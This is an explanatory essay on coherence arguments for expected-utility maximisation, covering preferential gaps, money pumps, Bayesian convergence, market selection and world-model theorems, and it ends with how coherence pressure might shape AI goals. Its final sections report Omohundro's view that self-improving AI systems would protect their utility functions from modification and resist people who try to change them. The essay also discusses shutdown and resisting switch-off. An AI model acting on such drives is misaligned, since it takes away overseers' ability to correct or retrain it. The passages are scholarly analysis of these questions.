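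Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had popularised the coherence argument, asked for a concrete case of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's examples to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that a rock is naturally described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He added that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be arbitrarily powerful. Another commenter compared these gaps to the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices. An agent that can't rank an apple against a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

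Suppose an agent violates transitivity because it prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it sometimes takes C. But if taking C means it can later upgrade to B for a penny and then to A for another penny, it foresees that it would accept both upgrades and end up with A minus two pence. It therefore takes A at once, and would do so even if A cost a penny. In that case, it would be paying to avoid extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent isn't pursuing a dominated strategy, because it never settles for something worse than it could have had.

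Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of this but thought the mistake was harmless, because one can fix the claim by adding the words "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences". A year later, Thornley replied that completeness and transitivity are a major part of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish. That seems right, since someone arguing that AI systems will have utility functions can't start by assuming that the systems can rank everything.

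Preferences are still constrained, because money pumps count against cycles and, under suitable conditions, one can represent an agent with gaps as a committee of several utility functions, which prefers one option to another only when every member agrees. Thornley also allows that AI systems trained in the usual way may be expected-utility maximisers for other reasons. He is interested in training systems to have gaps so that they let people shut them down.

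### A coherence theorem without trades

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) models an agent moving through a series of states, with no dealer or money pump. Each action has a known result, and only the final state can have value.

A robot in a house with a kitchen, a cellar and an attic can move to any room at every step, but it always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there although it could have gone to the cellar, so its behaviour is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the cellar. By the same reasoning, if it starts in the cellar, the cellar must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. This applies to every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal whichever room it starts in only if all three are equally valuable.

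The general theorem is that a policy is optimal only for uniform values if and only if inconsistent choices like these link all the final states together. The theorem therefore excludes some behaviour, but it allows both a robot that always goes to the kitchen and one that always goes to the cellar.

Wentworth and Lorell mean the theorem to apply to preferences revealed by choices. But if the motionless robot has preferential gaps between all three rooms, it could stay put forever without ending up worse off by its own preferences. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say the proof fails if the agent may not know which state it is in.

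### Leaders and successors

In April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presented a theorem that has two axioms and doesn't assume that agents have preferences.

The first is *consequentialism*. An agent faces a numbered list of actions, each of which leads to a lottery over a finite set of outcomes. The agent is a consequentialist if its choice depends only on that list. Even very odd agents can qualify, such as one that always takes action 1, or one that gives each outcome a number and picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

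The second axiom, *reflective stability*, concerns a retiring leader who must choose a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, whose probabilities don't depend on who gets the job. A candidate is faithful if, in every scenario, they would bring about the same lottery over outcomes as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a faithful candidate is available, the leader's choice leads to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

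The leader who aims for 12 fails this test. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, one offering a choice of 10 or 4 and the other a choice of 10 or 16. This leader would take 10 in both, so a faithful successor averages 10. A candidate who would take 10 in the first and 16 in the second averages 13, which is closer to 12. The leader therefore appoints someone who will choose differently than the leader would. A leader who maximizes expected value passes the test, because taking the best option in every scenario also gives the best average.

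The proof that only expected-utility maximisers pass begins with two succession problems that look identical to the leader. Suppose the only outcomes are that a firm grows or doesn't. In scenario 1, the leader chooses a 60% chance of growth when an 80% chance is available. In scenario 2, the leader chooses a 60% chance over a 40% chance. The first succession problem makes these scenarios equally likely. The second replaces scenario 2 with one in which every action gives a 40% chance of growth.

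| Succession problem | First candidate | Second candidate | Faithful candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 or scenario 2 | 60% or 60%, average 60% | 60% or 40%, average 50% | First |
| Scenario 1 or a fixed 40% | 80% or 40%, average 60% | 60% or 40%, average 50% | Second |

In both problems the leader sees the same list, a 60% chance of growth followed by a 50% chance. Stability requires choosing 60% in one problem and 50% in the other, but a consequentialist must respond to the same list in the same way. So a stable consequentialist must either prefer the higher chance of growth in every scenario or prefer the lower chance in every scenario.

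With more than two outcomes, we can draw an arrow from the lottery the leader chooses to each lottery it passes up. The same argument shows that no two arrows, even from different scenarios, point in opposite directions. Another succession problem shows that the arrows form a convex set. The separating hyperplane theorem, which we used earlier to derive a prior from an admissible rule, then gives a flat boundary with none of the arrows on one side. The direction perpendicular to this boundary gives the utilities.

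Some arrows may lie on the boundary itself, which happens when two lotteries have the same expected utility. A stable leader can't treat such ties arbitrarily, so a second utility function breaks them, then a third if necessary, until only one lottery is left. These agents differ slightly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's because they violate continuity, since any difference in the first utility, however small, outweighs every difference in the second.

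The argument relies heavily on the consequentialism axiom. Thornley's agent refuses the egg minus a dollar because it previously turned down the egg, so its choice depends on something other than the options currently available. The axiom excludes incomplete preferences partly by excluding this use of memory, which protects agents with such preferences from exploitation. Decision-tree separability plays much the same role in Gustafsson's money pump. Failing the stability test is also not necessarily bad. The leader who wanted 12 got 13, which is closer to the target than the 10 they could have had.

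A commenter objected that the axiom is either trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include the agent's actions, any agent can satisfy it. If they include only the effects of actions, people violate it whenever they climb a mountain for the sake of climbing. The respondent answered that the theorem treats outcomes as bare labels but requires that any action could lead to any of them. It can't handle an outcome such as "I climbed the mountain", because staying at home can't lead to it. The respondent conceded that counting actions as part of outcomes breaks the theorem, and that theorems purely about behaviour are not enough to describe human values.

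The post also acknowledges that people rarely appoint their own successors. It suggests that choosing a thought or a plan may be a little like choosing the agent one will be a moment later, but lists several ways the comparison fails. For example, thinking can improve an agent's predictions, whereas the choice of successor in the theorem does not affect the probabilities.

Even if the comparison were perfect, the utility function would still be unconstrained. The boundary can have any orientation, and reversing the sign of every utility gives another stable agent. Similarly, whether a leader wants to grow the firm or ruin it, they will appoint someone who shares that goal.

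### When two outcomes are the same

All these arguments depend on which outcomes count as the same. The taxi passenger loses $30 only if being in San Jose at the end is the same outcome as being there at the start. The philosopher John Broome examined this assumption through the case of Maurice, who can spend a holiday mountaineering, visiting Rome, or staying at home. Given a choice between mountaineering and Rome, Maurice picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between Rome and home, he picks home, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he picks mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

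This looks like a cycle. But Maurice can say that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome, because only the first is cowardly. He then has four outcomes, which he ranks as follows:

home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountains > home (mountains refused)

This ranking is transitive. Anyone can remove any cycle the same way, by counting "A when B was refused" as a new outcome, so transitivity then excludes no pattern of choices.

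Broome concludes that the axioms must be supplemented by a judgement about which differences can matter. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to care which holiday he refused, his preferences are consistent. If it isn't, the two ways of staying at home are one outcome, and his preferences form a cycle. Transitivity can't settle whether cowardice is a good reason, so someone has to decide that before using transitivity to judge his preferences.

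Thornley made a similar point in reply to Bushnaq. An AI might pay to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting what it wants. Katja Grace, replying to Shah for AI Impacts, observed that a traveller who buys a return ticket to Paris doesn't mind having paid an airline to end up at home.

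In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz (2022) finds the same difficulty in money pumps generally. If an outcome has to specify everything the agent cares about, it may have to specify the agent's earlier choices. A money pump requires the same outcome to occur at two points in a series of trades, which may then be impossible. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also require preferences over every possible lottery, some of which may make no sense. For example, someone who values fairness may care that a prize went to the winner of a fair draw, but that outcome can't be the certain result of handing the prize to a friend without a draw.

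As with Dutch books, Schwarz suggests considering an agent that cares only about money. Money pumps do work against such an agent, so it should maximise expected utility. If a single rule connects beliefs and desires to choices for all agents, that rule must agree with expected utility in this case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. This argument supports a way of pursuing desires, whatever they are, rather than a desire for money.

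### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes the freedom to describe outcomes to its limit. Let *h* be the whole history of what an agent has observed and done so far, and let *a* be its next action. For any policy at all, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get, so it maximises this utility function.

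The controller that runs the machine only when the alarm sounds did worse under every prior than one that obeys the alarm, but Shah's function gives it a utility of 100 over 100 days. A controller that departs from this policy once gets 99, and one that obeys the alarm gets 0. Shah's function can rank the worst rule best because, unlike the controller's original losses, it depends on the alarm.

The formula needs one correction if an agent's actions can end the process early. Suppose the policy is to shut down on the third of ten days. Following it gives a utility of 3. An agent that stayed on would get 0 for the third day, but could then follow the policy for the remaining seven days and finish with 9. Giving 0 for every step from the first departure onwards fixes this, because the agent that stayed on then gets only 2.

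Shah rejected the inference from "this AI maximises some expected utility" to "this AI pursues goals in the world, and is therefore dangerous if the goals are even slightly wrong". A robot whose motors follow a random number generator counts as an expected-utility maximiser under Shah's recipe, but it won't gather resources or resist people who try to switch it off. Shah argued that the theorems don't show that intelligent systems must be goal-directed, though he didn't deny that people might build systems that are.

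*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the point about the robot but argues that if it is *useful* to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. Shah's function for the twitching robot is useless in this sense, because nobody could write it down without already knowing every twitch. This is a fair way to separate goals from mere redescriptions. But whether such a model is useful for a particular AI is an empirical question that coherence doesn't settle.

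### Restricting what utility can be about

Requiring utility to depend only on states of the world, and not on how they came about, would block Shah's construction. The taxi passenger would then be wasting money. Wentworth and Lorell defend this restriction by arguing that if rewards at earlier steps are unrestricted, any policy is optimal for some reward, and that coherence was always about maximising utility over some specific kind of thing. In their view, coherence constrains what an agent does at a distance from the things it cares about, just as an electric field has to obey strict equations in a vacuum even though a suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field.

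Whether an agent's choices are consistent then depends on what a state includes. Another commenter on their theorem imagined an agent that can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach either of two prize rooms from both. It goes to room A if it came in at the front and to room B if it came in at the side. If a state is just a location, the agent is choosing inconsistently between the rooms. If the state also includes the door it used, the two paths never reach the same state, so there is no inconsistency.

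Real states often include their histories. The returning taxi passenger, for example, has three receipts and remembers Oakland. To rule out the circular trip, we have to describe the world coarsely enough to omit such details, and Shah remarked that the description would probably have to be limited to the features humans care about. Caring about history can also be reasonable. People want to keep their promises and to win without cheating, and a description that omits the past can't capture these preferences. Richard Ngo, another critic of the debate, called coherent behaviour in the real world "an incoherent concept".

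The restriction must also hold for the agent in question. As a commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* put it, a maximiser of this restricted kind may well be alarming, but the theorem gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be one. That reason would have to come from how people build and train it.

Another option is to let utility depend on anything, but to count only simple utility functions. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* does something like this. It compares two ways of choosing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random, with simpler ones more likely, and then picks a policy that suits it. A policy is more coherent the more likely it is under the second method relative to the first. Coherence is then a matter of degree, and a policy that is just an arbitrary list of actions for every possible history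 will score badly.

But simplicity depends on the language in which we describe the functions, just as AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior over environments. Some policies that look pointless also have short descriptions and maximise functions that are simple in plain English. A controller that always runs the machine maximises "1 for every day the machine runs", and one that runs it only on an alarm maximises "1 for every day on which running matches the alarm".

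Either kind of restriction can make coherence a real test of behaviour, but the restriction supplies the test's content, and the careful operator and the saboteur both still pass.

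## What corrects mistaken beliefs

Sensor readings can change the controller's opinion of the machine. A faulty machine sets off the alarm 80% of the time and a sound one 20%. A controller that conditionalises, in line with the betting argument, therefore multiplies its odds of a fault by 4 after each alarm and divides them by 4 after each silence, assuming the readings are independent given the machine's state. Five alarms in a row multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The last column of the table is for a controller that believes the two percentages are the other way round.

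| Prior probability of a fault | After five alarms, sensor read correctly | After five alarms, sensor read backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 99.995% | 1.8% |

All eight controllers are coherent and update their beliefs by the same rule. If the machine is in fact faulty, evidence corrects the bad prior of the second controller in the middle column, but it leads the fourth controller in the last column, which started out nearly right, to a badly mistaken belief. Coherence requires each controller to multiply its prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but that ratio depends on what the controller believes about the sensor.

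A prior of 0 can never be corrected, but a very small prior only delays the correction. A faulty machine sets off the alarm in 80 of 100 readings on average, so alarms outnumber silences by 60. A controller that starts with odds of a billion to one against a fault needs 15 more alarms than silences to reach roughly even odds, which takes about 25 readings.

Doubt about the sensor is of limited help. Suppose a controller assigns a 50% chance to a fault and a 10% chance to the sensor being wired backwards. As the alarms accumulate, its credence in a fault rises toward 0.9 but no higher. A faulty machine with correct wiring and a sound machine with reversed wiring both set off the alarm 80% of the time, so the controller would have to open the machine to tell them apart.

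### When opinions converge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two agents who watch the same sequence of events and conditionalise on what they see. If the two give probability zero to exactly the same events, both are certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition for merging as agreement on what events are possible.

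QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* distinguishes a one-way version from the mutual one. If one set of probabilities is true, an agent's forecasts converge to it as long as the agent doesn't rule out anything that has a positive true probability.

The condition also covers events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, which makes it more demanding than it looks. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads and another is certain that it has a 60% chance. Neither rules out any finite run of tosses. But the first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 50%, and the second gives that probability zero. However many tosses they see, they will still disagree about the chance of heads on the next one.

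Merging also guarantees only agreement, and the agreed opinion can be false. If two controllers start with priors of 0.05 and 0.95 and both read the sensor backwards, they will converge on the opinion that a faulty machine is sound.

Statisticians call a prior *consistent* if an agent who starts from it closes in on the truth as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, review when this happens. The requirement is mild when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a coin or a die. A gambler learning a coin's chance of heads will find it if the prior gives some probability to every interval around the true value, however short. But if the prior covers only chances from 0.5 to 1 and the true chance is 0.3, the gambler will settle on 0.5.

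Joseph Doob proved a much more general theorem in 1948. If different hypotheses predict different data, an agent with any prior will converge to the truth, except under a set of hypotheses to which that prior assigns probability zero. This doesn't guarantee success for every agent, because each agent's own prior determines which exceptions are negligible. For example, the theorem holds even for a controller that assigns probability zero to a fault. The controller fails to learn the truth only if the machine is faulty, which its prior rules out.

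### When more data makes things worse

With infinitely many possible outcomes, an agent whose prior doesn't rule out the truth can still become certain of something false. David Freedman found an example in 1963. An agent observes positive integers and wants to learn how often each one comes up. Each integer is in fact the number of tries until a first success, where every try has a 1/4 chance of success. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this true distribution, yet the agent becomes certain, as the data come in, that the chance of success is 3/4.

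Freedman later proved that, among all pairs of a prior and a true distribution on the integers, the pairs in which the agent learns the truth form a topologically negligible set. Doob's theorem still holds, because a set of hypotheses can be negligible under the agent's prior but topologically large. Freedman also found families of priors that lead the agent to the truth for every distribution on the integers, and showed that they include priors arbitrarily close to any given prior. A statistician can therefore avoid the problem here by choosing such a prior, but coherence alone doesn't guarantee that choice.

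Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, which he had built "with malice aforethought". Diaconis and Freedman therefore looked at a prior that a practising Bayesian had recommended for an ordinary problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for the error distribution is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. For some true error distributions, the Bayesian estimate keeps jumping between two wrong values, equally far above and below the right one, while the plain average of the measurements converges to the right value.

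A simplified case shows how a Bayesian estimate can favour a wrong value. Suppose the true value is 0 and every error is very close to either +2 or −2, with equal probability. The Bayesian estimate then behaves almost as if the errors followed a Cauchy curve. A Cauchy curve centred on 0 fits a pair of measurements at +2 and −2 rather badly, because both are far from the centre. Moving the centre to 1.73 brings it close to one measurement, while the curve's heavy tail still allows for the other, so the pair becomes 25/16 times as probable. A centre of −1.73 does equally well. After 100 measurements, 50 on each side, each of these wrong values is about five billion times as probable as the right one, and a small surplus of measurements on one side determines which of the two the estimate favours.

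Diaconis and Freedman expect the data to overwhelm the details of the prior when the number of unknowns is modest. They conclude that in problems with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They suggest a "what if" test, in which the statistician invents some data, computes what the prior would lead them to believe after seeing the data, and revises the prior if the answer is absurd. The test depends on the statistician's judgement of what is absurd, which the original prior had evidently failed to capture if it needs revision.

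Another kind of failure occurs when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. This is normal in applied statistics, where people usually hope that the agent will converge to the best hypothesis it has. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem in which the agent doesn't converge to it.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around 0. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The Bayesian has to predict y from x, using curves that range from a flat line to polynomials of degree 50. All the hypotheses assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false because the noise vanishes in half the cases. But the flat line at 0 is among the hypotheses, has a substantial prior probability, and gives the best possible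 predictions of y.

With 100 data points, the Bayesian fits a wavy curve that predicts badly. In the main experiments, which use many independent inputs instead of powers of x, more data moves the posterior towards increasingly complicated hypotheses. The points at (0, 0) cause these failures, although they lie on the correct line. Without them, ordinary Bayesian inference works very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen trace this to Bayes's theorem, under which a hypothesis gains weight according to the probability it gave to the data. A mixture of complicated curves can imitate uneven noise better than any single curve can. The Bayesian therefore does well when judged by the probabilities it assigns but badly when judged by squared error, so whether learning has failed depends on the loss function.

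Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 1/2, for example, an alarm would multiply the controller's odds by 2 instead of 4. Their algorithm chooses the power by checking how well the agent has been predicting. For the wavy curves it settles on about 0.4, which restores good predictions. Putting a prior on the power and learning it by Bayes's theorem doesn't work nearly as well. They caution that their data are artificial and that further study is needed to find out whether the same thing happens with real data.

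Checking predictions would not help the controller that reads its sensor backwards. It comes to believe that the machine is sound, and it expects a sound machine to set off the alarm 80% of the time. The alarm does go off that often, so the controller's predictions are accurate. It will discover the mistake only when it runs the machine and the machine breaks.

### Traders who never learn

Some processes, such as market trading, can reduce the influence of mistaken beliefs without changing anyone's mind. If traders bet on their beliefs, those with mistaken beliefs should lose money, and prices should come to reflect the beliefs of the rest. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis, and for decades they relied on it without proving it. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when it holds.

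*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), a survey by the same economists, gives a simple example, which we can adapt to the machine. Suppose the machine breaks down on 30% of days. One security pays $1 if it breaks down tomorrow, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Two equally rich traders put the chance of a breakdown at 0.3 and 0.5, and never revise these figures. Each trader's utility is the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan for each is to save a fixed share of wealth and divide the savings between the two securities in proportion to the chances that trader assigns to their paying out.

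The price of the breakdown security is the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 40 cents. At that price, a breakdown multiplies the accurate trader's savings by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the other's by 1.25. A day without one multiplies them by about 1.17 and 0.83. The inaccurate trader does better on breakdown days, but there are too few of them to make up for the other days. After 100 days with 30 breakdowns, the accurate trader is about 3,700 times as rich as the other, and the price is almost exactly 30 cents.

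The ratio of the traders' wealth changes by the same formula as the odds between two hypotheses under Bayes's theorem. The market as a whole therefore behaves like a Bayesian whose hypotheses are the traders, although no trader learns anything. It also has a Bayesian's limitations, so if the two traders had believed 0.4 and 0.5, the price would have converged to 40 cents and stayed wrong.

Blume and Easley's general result gives each trader a survival index:

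survival index = log(discount factor) − (distance of the trader's beliefs from the truth)

The discount factor, which measures patience, is the weight a trader gives to consumption one period later relative to consumption now. The distance is the *relative entropy*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happens to the trader's probability for it. It is 0 for the accurate trader and about 0.082 for the one who believes 0.5. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, that trader's share of consumption shrinks toward zero.

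If all traders are equally patient, those with the most accurate beliefs win. Otherwise, a more patient trader can win despite less accurate beliefs. For example, if the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.9 and the inaccurate one has 0.99, their indices are about −0.105 and −0.092, so the inaccurate trader takes over the market and the price converges to 50 cents.

Patience is the only preference that affects who survives in this market. Attitudes to risk don't appear in the formula, and the shape of traders' utility functions has no effect on survival as long as traders always want more, value each extra unit less than the one before, and would give up almost anything to avoid having nothing. The model also has only one good, so it represents a trader who saves for an orphanage and one who saves for a bomb in the same way.

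The result requires *complete markets*, in which traders can bet on every state. If nobody sells a security that pays out on a breakdown, the two traders can't bet on one with each other, so the accurate trader can't profit directly from being right. Traders can still act on their beliefs by saving more or less, but how much they save may depend on their attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley find that utility functions can then matter for survival and that the market may no longer favour accurate beliefs. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), they add that selection can also fail if total consumption grows too quickly.

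Expected-utility maximisation alone does not correct mistaken beliefs. The survey shows that practically any pattern of security prices is compatible with a market in which every trader maximises expected utility, because the traders may believe anything. Market selection can eliminate even traders who learn the truth. Suppose two Bayesians are equally patient and both have the truth among their hypotheses, but the first has to estimate three unknown quantities and the second only one. Both eventually find the truth, but the first takes longer. The ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's grows roughly in proportion to time, so the first trader's share of their combined wealth tends to zero.

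### What an agent must know to succeed at many things

A market removes agents with false beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a single agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an accurate model of its environment can be reconstructed from its choices alone.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Given a goal and the history so far, the agent returns an action.

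Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, whatever its inner workings and whether or not its preferences are coherent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a maximum failure rate. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve half the time.

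To extract the model, an observer sets the agent cleverly chosen either-or goals. Suppose the observer wants to know the chance that the machine breaks down during a day's work, and that someone repairs it after every breakdown. The observer offers the agent a choice:

- switch on a green lamp, then run the machine on 100 days with at most r breakdowns; or
- switch on a red lamp, then run it on 100 days with more than r breakdowns.

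The agent can't affect the number of breakdowns, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and the lamp shows which one it chose. If r is 0, a competent agent picks red, because 100 days without a breakdown are very unlikely. If r is 100, it picks green. The observer raises r one step at a time and notes where the agent switches. If the machine breaks down on 30% of days, a perfect agent switches at r = 30. The observer can learn the 30% rate this way without knowing anything about the machine, and can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

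An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which limits the accuracy. If p is the true probability of some transition, the estimate is off by at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an event's probability p is 0.3, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 on goals of depth 101 has an error of at most 0.07. The bound is about the same for an agent that maintains a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.1 and depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent might not know whether the event ever happens.

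Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether it works 51% or 99% of the time.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

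Someone who only watches a controller can't separate its prior from its losses, but the observer with the lamps avoids this problem by setting the goals. If the agent pursues those goals, anything else that guides its choices must be information about the environment.

The theorem also differs from Savage's, which attributes a prior to any agent with sufficiently orderly preferences, whether or not it knows anything. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is competent according to its own beliefs, rather than in the real environment, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, true or false. The procedure therefore recovers accurate beliefs only because the theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds.

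Three papers in 2026 relaxed the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that choose at random and don't see the whole state. The failure rate must then be below 1/2, because an agent that knew nothing and tossed a coin between the lamps would always have at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent has to be good at far fewer things.

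*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over many bets about future observations. An agent that does well on average can seldom choose the wrong side of a bet, except when the odds are close to even. But even if the agent bets perfectly, single bets don't reveal everything it would need for prediction. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), nobody tells the agent which task it faces. It can rely only on its own experience, so its information about the world has to be in its memory.

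### Beliefs that nothing tests

The results on markets and on general agents suggest an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. The careful operator and the saboteur want opposite things from the machine, but both need to read the sensor correctly. At even odds, reading it backwards raises the operator's expected loss from 1.5 to 6 and the saboteur's from −6 to −1.5. Each is worse off by 4.5 by their own standards, so both have a reason to correct the mistake.

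Nothing corrects goals in this way. If the operator adopted the saboteur's goal, its expected loss by its present standard would also rise from 1.5 to 6, and the saboteur would lose just as much by adopting the operator's. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the observer supplies the goal and can replace it at will, so an agent's good performance on every goal it receives doesn't show what it would pursue if left alone.

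The asymmetry isn't perfect, since the market did favour one preference, patience. It also depends on beliefs being tested, and many are not. The error bound allows a very capable agent to be wrong about rare events. Cifuentes shows that no procedure can recover hidden states that never affect what the agent observes. In an incomplete market, a trader can hold a false belief without losing money if no security's payoff depends on it. In all these cases, an agent's success constrains the belief as little as it constrains the agent's final goals.

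Acting on a false belief can even prevent an agent from correcting it. Suppose the machine is sound, but the controller has no sensor and can find this out only by running it. If the controller's credence in a fault is 0.4, the expected loss is 4 from running the machine and 3 from stopping it. A controller that considers one day at a time will therefore stop the machine every day and never learn that it is sound.

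Patience would help this controller, because running the machine once adds 1 to its expected loss but settles the question, which reduces its loss by an average of 3 on every later day. Patience doesn't help an agent with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, which expects to lose nearly all its future reward if it departs from its policy even once. The more that agent cares about the future, the less willing it is to test that belief.

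## Arguments that coherence pressure shapes the goals of capable AI

The careful operator and the saboteur both had consistent preferences from the start, but an AI system might not. Training, competition and self-modification tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources or lets others exploit the system. Some writers argue that this tendency, called *coherence pressure*, will make a system's preferences consistent, turn the system into something that pursues goals in the world, or even improve those goals.

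We can test all three claims on one example. Suppose an AI system chooses the plan for a factory's night shift. The fast plan runs every machine at full speed, the safe plan runs them slowly with extra staff, and the cheap plan runs only a few of them. The system compares any two plans on three measures and prefers the one that does better on more of them.

| Plan | Output | Cost | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
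| Fast | best | second | worst |
| Safe | second | worst | best |
| Cheap | worst | best | second |

The fast plan beats the safe plan on output and cost, the safe plan beats the cheap plan on output and injuries, and the cheap plan beats the fast plan on cost and injuries. The system's preferences therefore form a cycle, although the ranking on each individual measure is consistent.

### Making preferences consistent

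Suppose each change of plan costs $5 in lost work, and the system thinks each improvement is worth that much. It starts with the safe plan and pays $5 to switch to the fast one, $5 to switch to the cheap one and $5 to switch back. It ends with its original plan and $15 less.

Nobody has exploited the system here. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same point with a customer whose preferences among pizza toppings form a cycle. The penny the customer pays to go round the cycle can represent wasted time, which nobody else gains.

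A capable system has a reason to fix incoherent preferences because they waste resources it could use to pursue its goals. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that such systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

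*The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, explains why a system would want a utility function. A machine that only plays chess can manage with a simple goal. If it must also play checkers, it has to decide at each moment which game matters more, and a utility function can record the answer.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could save two more lives by switching, and have $900,000 left over. To avoid this kind of waste, the administrator has to make choices that fit some consistent price for a life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. But the argument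 doesn't show that all lives should count equally, since an administrator who values one child as much as five elderly people can be just as consistent.

The factory system has a similar freedom. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank three plans, and all six would stop the loss. Three of them reverse only one of the system's preferences:

| Preference reversed | New ranking | Measure with the same ranking |
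|---|---|---|
| Fast over safe | safe, cheap, fast | injuries |
| Safe over cheap | cheap, fast, safe | cost |
| Cheap over fast | fast, safe, cheap | output |

The safe plan comes first in one of these rankings, second in another and last in the third. Omohundro expects almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification, so a system's choice of ranking could be hard to undo. If the system settled on the ranking by cost, it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to move the safe plan up.

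### Why a capable system might stay inconsistent

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI will satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. One reason is that violating continuity doesn't lead to a sure loss. The money-pump argument for that axiom shows only that a violator may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. An AI that considered some outcome infinitely bad might do this deliberately.

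Bales also points out that organisations under strong competitive pressure still have exploitable preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and a board of three directors with consistent preferences can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The factory system has the same problem, with measures in place of directors. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

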